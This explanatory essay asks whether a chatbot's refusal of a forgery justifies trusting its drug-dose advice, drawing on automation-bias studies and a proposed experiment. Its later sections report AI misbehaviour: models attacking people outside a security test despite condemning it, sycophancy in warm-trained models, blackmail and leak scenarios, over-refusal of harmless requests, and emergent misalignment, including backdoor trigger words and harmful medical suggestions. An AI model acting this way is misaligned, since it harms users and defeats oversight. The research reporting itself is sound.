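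Ullrich and colleagues also tested whether a first impression affects later checking. Before the trip, each participant watched the robot prepare food either successfully or badly. Those who saw it succeed started with a trust score of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw it do badly. By week 3 the gap had shrunk to 0.9 points. The demonstration had no detectable effect on how often people checked. Customer reviews made a smaller difference to initial trust (5.3 for good reviews and 4.7 for bad ones), and that difference disappeared within a week.

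This counts against the idea that one impressive display will keep people from checking for long. A larger share of cats died among people who saw the good demonstration (64 per cent, compared with 52 per cent), but that could be chance. With about 55 people in each condition, only a difference of about 26 points could be reliably detected. There was also no real cat at stake. And the demonstration showed the robot doing the same job it would later do, so it was much better evidence of how the robot would perform than an AI's refusal is of whether the AI will get a dose right. If an impression based on relevant evidence faded this quickly, one based on a refusal might fade at least as fast, provided the user keeps checking.

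### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

Results from experiments with students and imaginary cats may not apply to trained professionals treating patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

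Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the model, so these averages include those who didn't.

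The averages also include three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without the chatbot. Some of the loss may reflect the help that physicians given bad advice missed, so the result can't show how much worse they did than they would have on their own.

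In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of consultations a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct initial judgement.

They also examined how strongly the AI's number pulled on the experts' own. A standard measure of this is the *weight of advice*:

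(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's advice about 0.54. In a related analysis of their own data, the AI had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate. That much influence is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person being advised, but it becomes a problem because people give bad advice similar weight.

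Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a language model made by itself. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answer with links to medical sources and let them change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong (35 per cent), the physician gave up the right answer. This rate is far higher than the pathologists' 7 per cent, partly because it counts only decisions where a wrong answer from the model could mislead a physician who was right. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one made up about 3 per cent of all 736 decisions.

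Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept the model's answer may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, checking the sources did not always protect them, because the model had chosen those sources. If the woman asks the chatbot for a link to support its dose, she is relying on it a second time, whereas the leaflet that came with the tablets has no connection to the chatbot.

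### Experience, training and warnings

Experience seems to reduce unchecked reliance but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

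| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those cases wrong. The test is rare because the first ten suggestions were correct, so professionals saw the system succeed before it made errors. But there was no comparison group that saw errors from the beginning, so we can't tell how much the good start contributed to the radiologists' mistakes.

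Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided judgement, relied less on the AI. Time pressure made the pathologists rely on it more. They did not abandon right answers more often under time pressure, but their mistakes were larger. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice, followed by the least experienced physicians. Someone with a headache and no medical training lacks the experience that protected the best of these professionals, and may also lack their patience.

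Training has had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the pilot a partner to help watch the instruments. Students who learned specifically about errors of commission and omission followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But when the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it just as often as everyone else, because a wary person can check a wrong instruction but gets no reminder to check when the aid is silent.

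The physicians in Pakistan had far more training than that and still lost accuracy, but the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it, because all of them had it. A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested help at the moment of decision. Its 72 AI-trained physicians could consult GPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the data are compatible with a gain of about 1 to 14 points.

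Unlike a general warning, the traffic light has the advantage of showing which answer to doubt. But a green light beside a wrong answer could make people believe that answer more, a risk Pennycook and colleagues found with labels on headlines. The overall gain in the trial suggests that the lights did more good than harm, at least where half the cases contained a serious error.

### Abandoning an aid after one mistake

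A large body of research, however, seems to show that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. After watching the algorithm make mistakes, people often chose the human, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the topic have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

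The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one 17 times, but kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model had offered the right one. They therefore missed more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, cites research by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall. The pilot's own participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them than in the correct ones.

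The findings conflict partly because the studies asked people to make different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster, which invites them to think about its record. Skitka's students already had an aid on the screen and had to decide, at each event, whether to look beyond it. A person can rate an aid poorly when asked and still follow its next instruction while busy, as those students did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

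The other difference is whether people can see the mistake, since an error that nobody notices can't provoke aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters made their errors in plain view, and so did the feeding robot. After the robot failed, trust fell to 3.4, below its starting level of 5.0, although the robot had worked on 25 days out of 28. People who had read good reviews of it ended up trusting it less than those who had read bad ones (2.98 versus 3.87), perhaps because they felt more let down. If a chatbot's good conduct raises expectations in the same way, a visible error afterwards could reduce trust by more than the good conduct had increased it.

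People may tolerate errors better when they keep some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. A chatbot's user can always modify its advice, for example by taking one tablet when it suggests two. Feeling in control might make her more comfortable with the chatbot without making her any better at spotting a wrong dose.

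### Why a mistaken belief can last

Users who check answers less also see less of the evidence that could correct a mistaken belief, because they seldom learn of errors any other way.

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to a share *w* of drug questions, and a user checks a share *c* of its answers, chosen at random. If her checks find every error and she counts each unchecked answer as correct, the chatbot will seem to be right this often:

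1 − *cw*

If users count unchecked answers as correct, a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time will seem 90 per cent reliable to someone who checks half its answers and 98 per cent reliable to someone who checks one in ten. The second user therefore has less apparent reason to check. Over 20 questions, the first user has a 12 per cent chance of finding no errors, and the second has a 67 per cent chance. A more careful user would leave unchecked answers out of her estimate, but if she checked only one in ten, she would have about two results to go on.

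A small push at the start can therefore have a larger effect later. If a refusal makes the woman skip the leaflet the first few times, each dose that causes no problems may look like more proof that the chatbot gives reliable advice about medicines, and she can stay confident even after she has forgotten the refusal. This goes beyond the evidence, because no experiment here began with a refusal and then tracked how much people checked. In the quiz with the warm chatbot, tone did not reduce checking, and the feeding robot's good demonstration had no clear effect on checking either.

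Aversion can last for the same reason, which is that a person's existing opinion of an aid determines whether she collects evidence against that opinion. Someone who drops a useful aid after one bad answer never sees the good ones that would have changed her mind.

She can avoid this by deciding whether to check based on how harmful a mistake would be. If she would gladly spend 1,000 minutes reading leaflets to avoid one wrong dose, a one-minute check is worthwhile unless she thinks the chance of an error is below one in a thousand. Even the user who wrongly believes her chatbot is 98 per cent reliable should therefore read the leaflet, and doing so would start to show her that she is wrong.

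## How much good conduct in a few cases really predicts

If the woman with the painkiller skips the leaflet because the chatbot refused to forge a payslip, she may have read too much into the refusal. To show that she has, we need to know how much the refusal should have increased her trust in the chatbot.

### A benchmark for the refusal

Suppose 60 per cent of chatbots are reliable about drug doses, and the woman doesn't know whether hers is one of them. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the reliable chatbots and 85 per cent of the unreliable ones would refuse to forge a payslip. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 570 of the 600 reliable ones and 340 of the 400 unreliable ones would refuse. About 63 per cent of those 910 are reliable, so seeing the refusal should raise her confidence that her chatbot is reliable from 60 to about 63 per cent. If it rises to 75 per cent, she has overgeneralized by about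 12 percentage points.

This is Bayes' rule again. If a share *p* of systems are reliable, and a share *a* of the reliable ones and *b* of the unreliable ones produce a certain display, then the chance that a system is reliable after producing it is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

How well the display distinguishes reliable chatbots from unreliable ones depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A rise from 60 to 75 per cent is justified only if reliable chatbots refuse twice as often as unreliable ones. Nobody has measured these shares for payslips and painkillers, so the table starts from 60 per cent in every case and shows how the answer changes with different assumptions.

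| Assumption | Reliable systems showing it | Unreliable systems showing it | Justified belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most systems refuse | 95% | 85% | 63% |
| Both kinds refuse equally often | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Unreliable systems seldom refuse | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| The display is rare, especially among unreliable systems | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| Unreliable systems refuse more often | 85% | 95% | 57% |

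Good conduct that few chatbots show can be strong evidence of reliability. If few chatbots ask about a user's kidneys before naming a dose, and nearly all that do are reliable, asking is much better evidence than a refusal. Conduct that almost every chatbot shows can't be strong evidence. If 910 chatbots in 1,000 refuse, a refusal could raise the belief that a chatbot is reliable from 60 per cent to only 66 per cent, even if all 600 reliable ones refuse.

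Under the same assumptions, bad conduct is much more informative than good conduct. Thirty reliable chatbots and 60 unreliable ones would forge the payslip, so seeing the forgery should lower the woman's belief that the chatbot is reliable from 60 to 33 per cent. That change is about ten times as large as the one the refusal justifies.

Seeing more refusals doesn't necessarily help. If each were independent evidence, ten would raise the belief to 82 per cent. But a chatbot that refuses to forge one payslip will almost certainly refuse to forge the next, so later refusals add very little evidence.

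The woman needs to know whether this dose is right. Suppose reliable chatbots answer 95 per cent of drug questions correctly and unreliable ones 70 per cent. Under these assumptions, the refusal raises the chance that the dose is right from 85 per cent to 85.7 per cent, which gives her almost no reason to change her mind about the leaflet.

People sometimes change their minds too little, as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did, though they were learning from an assistant's answers and not from its conduct.

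### Why conduct and ability might go together

The strongest reason to expect a link is that a company with enough money and skilled staff can work on both refusals and medical answers. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable current AI systems tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence itself. People who assume that capable machines are moral may therefore be roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and could badly misjudge a capable model released without such training.

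Even if refusing the forgery and being reliable about doses have a common cause, the first may be only weak evidence of the second. Suppose half of all chatbots come from careful developers, and that 98 per cent of those chatbots refuse the forgery and 75 per cent are reliable about doses. Of the other half, 80 per cent refuse and 45 per cent are reliable. Overall, 60 per cent are reliable, as before. A refusal raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 55 per cent, which raises the chance that the chatbot is reliable to only 61.5 per cent.

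In this example, the refusal is useful only as a clue about the developer. Someone who already knows how careful the developer is would learn nothing more about doses from the refusal. Most users know which company made their chatbot, and many have some opinion of it, so they may already have taken into account much of what they could learn from a refusal.

There is better evidence that different abilities go together. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and compared the models' rankings on 48 of those benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. So a model that reasons better than others also tends to know more. This gives users some reason to carry trust from one task to another.

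But a model can be much better at some tasks than at others, even when performance on those tasks is correlated across models. The chatbots with the best grammar could also be the best at pharmacology, for example, while every chatbot is much worse at pharmacology than at grammar. A user who sees perfect grammar could then correctly conclude that her chatbot is better than most at pharmacology and still overestimate how often it gets doses right.

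Some tests of good conduct are partly tests of ability. In one question from a widely used bias benchmark, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Good conduct that takes careful reasoning can therefore be evidence of ability, but recognising an open request for a forged document takes little reasoning, so it is weaker evidence.

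Good results on one test can also go with worse results on another. In another bias benchmark, models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and are penalised for giving different answers for different groups. Models that scored well on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this benchmark. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned more about real inequalities and use that information in their predictions.

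### Safety and knowledge across models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested more directly whether models that know more also refuse more harmful requests. They compared each model's combined score on two knowledge tests with how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an expanded group of 41 models, it was 0.34, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.60.

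We can use these correlations to check the invented figures in the payslip example. Suppose that knowledge and safety both follow a bell curve across models, that the top 60 per cent for knowledge are reliable about doses, and that the top 91 per cent for safety refuse the forgery. Seeing a model refuse the forgery would then justify raising the belief from 60 to about 62.5 per cent if the correlation is 0.34, or to 60.6 per cent if it is 0.08. General knowledge is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy about doses, but an increase of two or three points seems a reasonable guess.

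Other comparisons also suggest a weak link. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models chose to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between their safety and their ratings on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Models also behaved worse in tests involving cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) than in tests on other subjects.

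*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks on the models' safeguards (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation almost disappeared (−0.03) after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. A model that knew unusually much in one language was therefore hardly more likely to be unusually safe in that language. Safety also varied more than knowledge did. In English, models averaged 89.2 per cent on the knowledge test and attacks succeeded 34.5 per cent of the time. In Spanish, the figures were 87.7 and 48.3 per cent. The difference may partly reflect the countries that the questions were about, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that behaves well in one language will do so in another.

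Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models did worse on some kinds of conduct. They put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to avoid this less often (a correlation of −0.44), though the correlation weakened to −0.16 among 40 models. Small groups of models can be very misleading here. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18.

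The developer seems to matter more than knowledge. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for over half of the variation in how models ranked on resisting jailbreaks, and about a third for avoiding blackmail and leaks. A model's refusal may therefore be a reasonable clue to how much effort its developer puts into refusals. Among models from the same developer, however, more knowledgeable ones were not consistently safer.

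### What a refusal does predict

A refusal is better evidence about similar refusals than about other behavior. One test used by Wang and colleagues consists of harmful tasks that take several steps, and another consists of forbidden requests disguised by jailbreaks. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. Someone who sees a chatbot refuse to forge a payslip can therefore be more confident that it would refuse to forge a bank statement.

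Even this depends on how researchers measure refusal. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings from different refusal tests often agreed poorly. The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests where models write their own replies. Picking the right answer to a question about a harmful request may be quite different from refusing the request.

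A refusal may also show only that a model is cautious. Desai and colleagues found that the better models were at refusing harmful requests, the worse they tended to be at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example from a test in which models read records of an AI system's actions and judge whether they are safe. A program that called every record unsafe would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 models tested, although it could not tell safe records from unsafe ones.

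A single good score can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on the test of harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless and had the second-lowest score on a difficult science test. The harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well partly because it isn't capable enough to complete the tasks.

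The woman could test whether her chatbot was using judgement by asking for something legitimate that resembles the forgery, such as a blank payslip template for a small business. If it helped with the template and refused the forgery, she would know it could tell the two apart, but she would still know very little about how well it understood medicines.

### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

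Experiments on *emergent misalignment* are the best evidence that a model's conduct in one area can be connected to its conduct in many others. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained to behave badly at one narrow task then behaves badly at unrelated ones.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks…*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for Nazi ideology, to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. In one answer, the retrained model suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy.

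Other kinds of training had similar effects. Betley and colleagues told one model to be evil and had it produce lists of numbers. They then used those lists to train a second model to continue lists of numbers, and it too gave misaligned answers. They also describe work by other researchers in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

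When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the bad behaviour didn't spread. Betley and colleagues suggest that what spreads is the intention the assistant seems to have. If that is right, a refusal that comes from a general tendency to avoid harming people should be better evidence of good conduct elsewhere than one that comes from a narrow rule against forging documents. The woman can't tell which of these led to the refusal she saw.

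These results justify treating serious misconduct as a warning about other tasks. If a chatbot quietly sabotages a user's code, the user has good reason to doubt its medical advice too. The results are much weaker evidence that good conduct spreads. Models that had extra training on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, but the original GPT-4o already gave no misaligned answers to these questions, so there was no room for improvement.

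The experiments also show that a refusal can be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Someone who compared the two kinds of model and picked the one that refused would get the one more likely to give malicious advice in answer to an innocent question.

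A few good answers wouldn't rule out the problem either. If a model gives a misaligned answer to one question in five, a user who asks five questions has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. In practice, the chance depends on what she asks. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Betley and colleagues found more of it when the format of a question resembled the training examples. They also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular word, which an ordinary user might never type.

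### Friendlier models that make more mistakes

The closest real parallel to the payslip case is a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

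The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. A warm model may therefore do worst when the person asking is in pain and half expects a certain dose.

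Yet the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so seeing a refusal would not help a user tell which of the two she had. In Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* would be equal, as in the second row of the table. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not have helped much either, because the warm models' scores barely changed, except for a fall in the smallest model's knowledge score.

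Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the models similar training with replies in a cold, direct style, to check whether the extra training itself was responsible. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so warmth seems to have caused most of the decline. The result shows that a developer can make a chatbot more pleasant and less accurate without changing how often it refuses. Friendly chatbots in general may still be as accurate as unfriendly ones, since a company can train for accuracy as well.

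### Condemning an action and doing it anyway

A user can also judge a chatbot's morals by asking what it thinks is right, but its answer may not predict what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an example after a security test in July 2026 went wrong. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack people unconnected to the test, though the institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

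The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the simulation.

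These were demanding security tests, so they don't show how often a chatbot's words and actions conflict in ordinary use. Still, seeing a chatbot refuse to help with a forgery is better evidence about its conduct than asking it whether forgery is wrong, though neither tests what it knows about painkillers.

### Displays that somebody chose

The calculations so far assume that the user sees whatever the chatbot happens to do. But many people first see an AI system behave well in a company's demonstration or a shared screenshot, and a case picked because it was impressive is weaker evidence than one picked at random.

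Suppose a good chatbot refuses 95 per cent of fraudulent requests and a bad one refuses 50 per cent, and a user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a certain chatbot is good. If she picks one fraudulent request at random and sees the chatbot refuse it, her belief should rise to 74 per cent. But if she sees the same refusal because the developer tried 20 requests and published one refusal, her belief should stay at about 60 per cent, because even a bad chatbot would almost certainly refuse at least one of the 20.

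The developer could make the evidence far stronger by choosing the 20 requests in advance and publishing every result. A good chatbot would refuse about 19 of them and a bad one about 10, so readers could nearly always tell from the results which kind it was. Critics can also mislead people by selecting results, since someone who tries hundreds of requests can probably find an embarrassing failure even in a chatbot that rarely fails.

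Selection can also happen during training. Developers know that users and journalists will try obvious requests for illegal help, so they have good reason to train their models to refuse them. This may explain the refusal of the forged payslip, even though nobody picked it out to impress the woman. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people who look for faults in a chatbot tend to look for obvious ones. As developers get better at preventing these, good and bad chatbots will seem more alike to anyone who tests them this way.

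The woman can avoid much of this problem by choosing her own test. She could pick a medicine from her cupboard, ask the chatbot for the dose and check the answer against the leaflet. If, as before, we assume that reliable chatbots are right 95 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 70 per cent, her confidence that the chatbot is reliable about doses should rise from 60 to 67 per cent after one correct answer, and to 79 per cent after three about different medicines. Even one checked answer would be better evidence than the refusal, which could not have justified confidence above 66 per cent even if every reliable chatbot refused.

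## How to measure overgeneralized trust

A chatbot's refusal to forge a payslip should barely change people's confidence in its answers about medicines. To measure how much their confidence does change, researchers would need to show people the refusal, record what they then believe about the chatbot, and see whether they decide to act on its medical advice.

### From a flat-hunting chat to a medicine quiz

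Each participant would first have a short conversation about renting a flat, using a chatbot that was new to them. The chatbot would do one of four things, chosen at random for each participant.

| Group | What the chatbot does in the first chat |
|---|---|
| Ethical display | Refuses to write a false payslip |
| Neutral exchange | Writes a note asking a landlord to move a viewing |
| Display of skill | Finds an arithmetic mistake in a landlord's list of charges |
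| Misconduct | Agrees to write the false payslip and starts on it |

The neutral exchange is the baseline. Without it, researchers could not tell whether good conduct had raised trust or bad conduct had lowered it. The display of skill shows whether the experiment can detect an effect. If people trusted the chatbot no more after watching it catch a mistake, a null result for the refusal would be weak evidence that refusals don't affect trust.

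The replies should match in length, tone and polish. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a language model's explanations how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A refusal twice as long as the neutral note might therefore raise trust just by being longer.

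Two of the four groups ask the chatbot for a forgery, and making that request might make people more wary whatever the chatbot replies. To test this, a small fifth group could make the same request and see only a connection error.

Everyone would then answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about medicines, such as whether someone can take two particular tablets on the same day. The researchers would write the chatbot's replies in advance, 15 right and 5 wrong. For each question, participants could open a leaflet that contained the correct answer and took half a minute to read. They would earn a small bonus for every correct answer, but would not learn which of their answers were correct until the end.

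Participants probably couldn't spot the wrong replies just by reading them, which makes the leaflet important. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. After their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement. Here, the researchers would also have to correct every wrong answer about a medicine before participants left, because they might otherwise go on believing it.

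### Four outcomes

The researchers would record:

- **Acceptance of wrong advice:** the share of the five wrong replies that a participant follows
- **Acceptance of right advice:** the share of the 15 right replies that she follows
- **Checking:** the share of questions for which she opens the leaflet before answering
- **Stated probability:** how likely she thinks it is that the chatbot's reply is correct, from 0 to 100 per cent

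Asking people for a probability before each answer would remind them to check. The researchers could instead ask for it on a few extra questions at the end, with no leaflet and the same proportion of correct replies.

Researchers should count how often people follow the chatbot's right advice and its wrong advice separately, rather than only how often they follow it overall. The invented figures below show why. In both versions of the result, the refusal raises acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points.

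| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the neutral exchange | 40% | 70% | 62.5% | 13.5 |
| After the refusal, version A | 50% | 78% | 71% | 14.2 |
| After the refusal, version B | 50% | 61% | 58% | 11.7 |

In version A, people accept more of the chatbot's advice, both good and bad, and get more questions right because the chatbot is usually right. In version B, they become worse at telling good advice from bad and get fewer questions right. A researcher who looked only at the total in version B would conclude that the refusal had made people rely on the chatbot less.

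A simple model may explain the results in the two versions. It assumes that people who open the leaflet always answer correctly, and that people who don't open it accept right and wrong advice equally often. The acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice then equals the share of questions on which people checked the leaflet. That share is 30 per cent after the neutral exchange, 28 per cent in version A and 11 per cent in version B. When people don't check, they accept the advice 57 per cent of the time after the neutral exchange, 69 per cent in version A and 56 per cent in version B. Under this model, the refusal in version A mainly makes people more willing to accept unchecked advice, while in version B it makes them check the leaflet less often. The records of who opened the leaflet would show whether this is correct.

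Even version A could be harmful. Out of 20 questions, people accept 1.2 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. The change does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is easy to believe when the wrong answer is a dangerous dose.

### Subtracting the warranted change

The stated probabilities give a direct measure of overgeneralized trust, which is the observed change in belief minus the warranted change:

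(average belief after the refusal − average belief after the neutral exchange) − warranted change

Suppose people who saw the refusal put the chance that a reply is correct at 80 per cent, people who saw the neutral exchange put it at 72 per cent, and the refusal warrants a rise of 1 point. Overgeneralized trust is then 7 points, the 8-point difference minus the warranted 1. If the chatbot is right 75 per cent of the time, people who saw the refusal also overtrust it by 5 points. Researchers should report each group's average as well as the difference, since people can read too much into a refusal and still trust the chatbot too little.

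The warranted change is the least certain number in the formula, because it depends on how often accurate and inaccurate chatbots refuse such requests in the real world. Researchers could publish the result for several plausible values, such as 0, 1 and 3 points. Or they could make the warranted change exactly zero for some participants by telling them that the chatbot was picked at random from a pool of 100, that half the pool answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly and the other half 60 per cent, and that both halves refuse requests for forgeries equally often. This explanation may also make participants reason more carefully than usual, so any remaining effect would be strong evidence of a mistake.

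Asking participants for an estimate both before and after the first chat, as Vafa and colleagues did in their survey, would show how much each person's estimate changed. But being asked twice gives participants a hint that what happened in between should matter, which would be hard to miss if all that happened was a refusal. Asking each group once, at the end, avoids this and still gives the average change.

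### What a trust questionnaire can separate

Stated probability measures people's beliefs about particular answers, so researchers would also need a questionnaire to find out whether the refusal made the chatbot seem good in the first place. The obvious choice is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), because it has separate questions about morality and performance and researchers have already used it in several chatbot studies.

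Malle and Ullman describe the second version of the scale as having 20 items, four for each of five qualities. Two of the qualities, reliable and competent, concern performance. The other three, ethical, transparent and benevolent, concern morality. There is also a 10-item short form with two items for each quality, which therefore has six moral items and four performance items. Cheng and colleagues' version had the same split:

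- **Moral trust:** is moral, is truthful, is considerate, has integrity, is genuine, has goodwill
- **Performance trust:** is dependable, is capable, is consistent, is meticulous

People rate each item from 0 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings in each group of items. Malle and Ullman also let people answer "Does Not Fit" if a word seems absurd for the machine.

A halo effect can distort these scores in two ways. A participant who likes the chatbot may give it a 6 for everything without thinking about what each word means. Or she may interpret the performance words morally. "Dependable" and "meticulous" can describe someone who keeps promises and follows rules, so a person could reasonably raise both ratings after a refusal without expecting the chatbot to know any more about medicines. Conversely, "truthful" is meant to measure moral trust, but a chatbot that gets facts wrong may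 seem untruthful. A rise in performance trust is therefore weak evidence that participants trust the chatbot more on drug doses, unless the probabilities they state rise too.

The evidence on whether the subscales can be separated is mixed. The older version's subscales overlapped in Ullman and Malle's experiment with the airport robot. But Malle and Ullman report that in the last study of Ullman's dissertation, ratings on all five subscales of the newer version changed differently depending on the kind of news people received. News about kindness, for example, changed benevolence ratings more than the others. Overlap also occurred with a different questionnaire, used in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). Ratings of an AI's benevolence and integrity were so highly correlated (.966) that the researchers merged them, though they kept trust in its functioning separate.

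A scale that gives only a total score would be worse for this purpose. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used scale of trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A refusal could raise the total by raising only the integrity rating, and a careless reader would conclude that people trusted the system's answers more.

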